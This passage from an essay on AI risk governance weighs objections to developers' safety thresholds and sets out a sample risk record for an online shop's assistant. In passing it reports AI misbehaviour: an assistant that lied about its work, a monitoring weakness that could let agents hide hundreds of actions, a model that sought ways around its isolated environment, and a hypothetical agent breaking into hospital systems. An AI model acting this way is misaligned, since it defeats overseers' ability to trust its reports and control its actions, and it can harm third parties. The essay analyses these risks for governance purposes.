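| OpenAI's training guidelines | Several senior managers, each with a veto | An argument about alignment, containment and monitoring | Misbehavior during training; an alert that nobody answers |
| EU code | The developer; the Commission can intervene | Risk tiers, safety margins, a written justification | A change that undermines the justification; a scheduled update |

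### Objections to these rules

Competition can change a developer's safety threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

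When a rival has released an unsafe model, there is an argument for relaxing the rules on misuse, because refusing to help a criminal prevents little harm if the rival's model already offers the same help. That argument doesn't extend to the rules on whether a model stays within its limits. An agent that exceeds its limits and breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not a rival has released an equally unsafe agent.

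Common standards would reduce the pressure. On December 1, 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported an OpenAI proposal that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, which could settle some of these questions, though a body run by the companies would face the next objection.

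Developers also judge the safety of their own models, which they know best. OpenAI did decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called that a decision in the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so the case is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a dangerous model served its customers very well but harmed other people.

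Outside assessors help if they can check the claims that matter. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes. A problem shouldn't count as addressed just because its developer says it is fixed, especially when the outside assessors who found it could test for it again.

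In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. A court can overrule a company, but it is poorly equipped to write technical criteria quickly.

Finally, averages can hide who bears the harm. Suppose a product has a million users and an average risk of death of one in a million per year, at the bottom of the British bands. If the whole risk falls on 1,000 users in a mental health crisis, each faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the British limit for the public. Yu and colleagues note that researchers have documented greater harms to vulnerable groups but seldom include them in safety tests.

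Judging harm by the size of a single incident can be similarly misleading. OpenAI's governance framework gives as examples of severe harm more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sixty separate deaths after bad replies from a model wouldn't fit that example, even though the total is above 50.

A developer can answer this objection by setting limits for the most exposed group as well as for the average. But small groups provide little data. If 300 conversations contain no harmful reply, the developer can conclude only that the rate of harmful replies is probably below 1%. The developer may have to run extra tests for that group, or take extra precautions to protect it while the rate is uncertain.

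People who never use the product can also be harmed. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that companies should train their agents only if they can guarantee that the agents won't interfere with other people's systems, however hard that is. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for the damage and did so. This is reasonable for a website that goes down for an hour. Compensation isn't adequate for a death or for damage the company can't afford, so those cases need a limit that applies even if the company is willing to pay.

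### What to write down

Whoever closes a problem should leave a record that lets somebody else reopen it. The online shop's record might look like this, if it has two million conversations a year:

| Entry | The shop's decision on leaked addresses |
|---|---|
| Scope | The current model, answering customers on the shop's website; not the new telephone assistant |
| Rate or argument | One leak per 200,000 conversations, measured in real use, with its margin of error; the limit is one per 100,000 |
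| Residual risk | About ten leaked addresses a year, mostly to people who already know the customer's name |
| Owner | The security engineer, who can disconnect the database without asking anyone |
| Expiry date | Six months from now |
| Triggers for review | A new model; attempts in more than 1 in 500 conversations; a leak that puts someone in danger; the loss of any of the three employees who block new tricks |

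The current rate assumes that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains an attempt. The shop would reach its limit if attempts doubled, so the trigger for attempts is 2 in 1,000. The number of leaks doesn't fully describe the residual risk, because one leak to a violent former partner can do more harm than ten to curious neighbors. The shop should give extra protection to customers who tell it they are in danger.

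If the shop disconnected the database instead, the record would contain the design argument rather than the rate, and the triggers would be changes that could invalidate that argument. The record would still name an owner.

Triggers matter because tests before release can miss failures. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work on a problem for a long time. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often looked for a way around them. OpenAI's tests hadn't caught all the resulting failures, so the company paused access to the model and later restored it in a limited form.

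An expiry date covers the changes that nobody thought to list, but it works only if something happens automatically when the date passes. If nobody renews the shop's decision within six months, the assistant should lose its connection to the address database, so that the risk continues only if someone decides to accept it again.

The finance director and the security engineer can also both sign the record. It includes the statement the director wants, that leaks are under the limit, and lists the three employees' jobs among the conditions for that statement, as the engineer wants.
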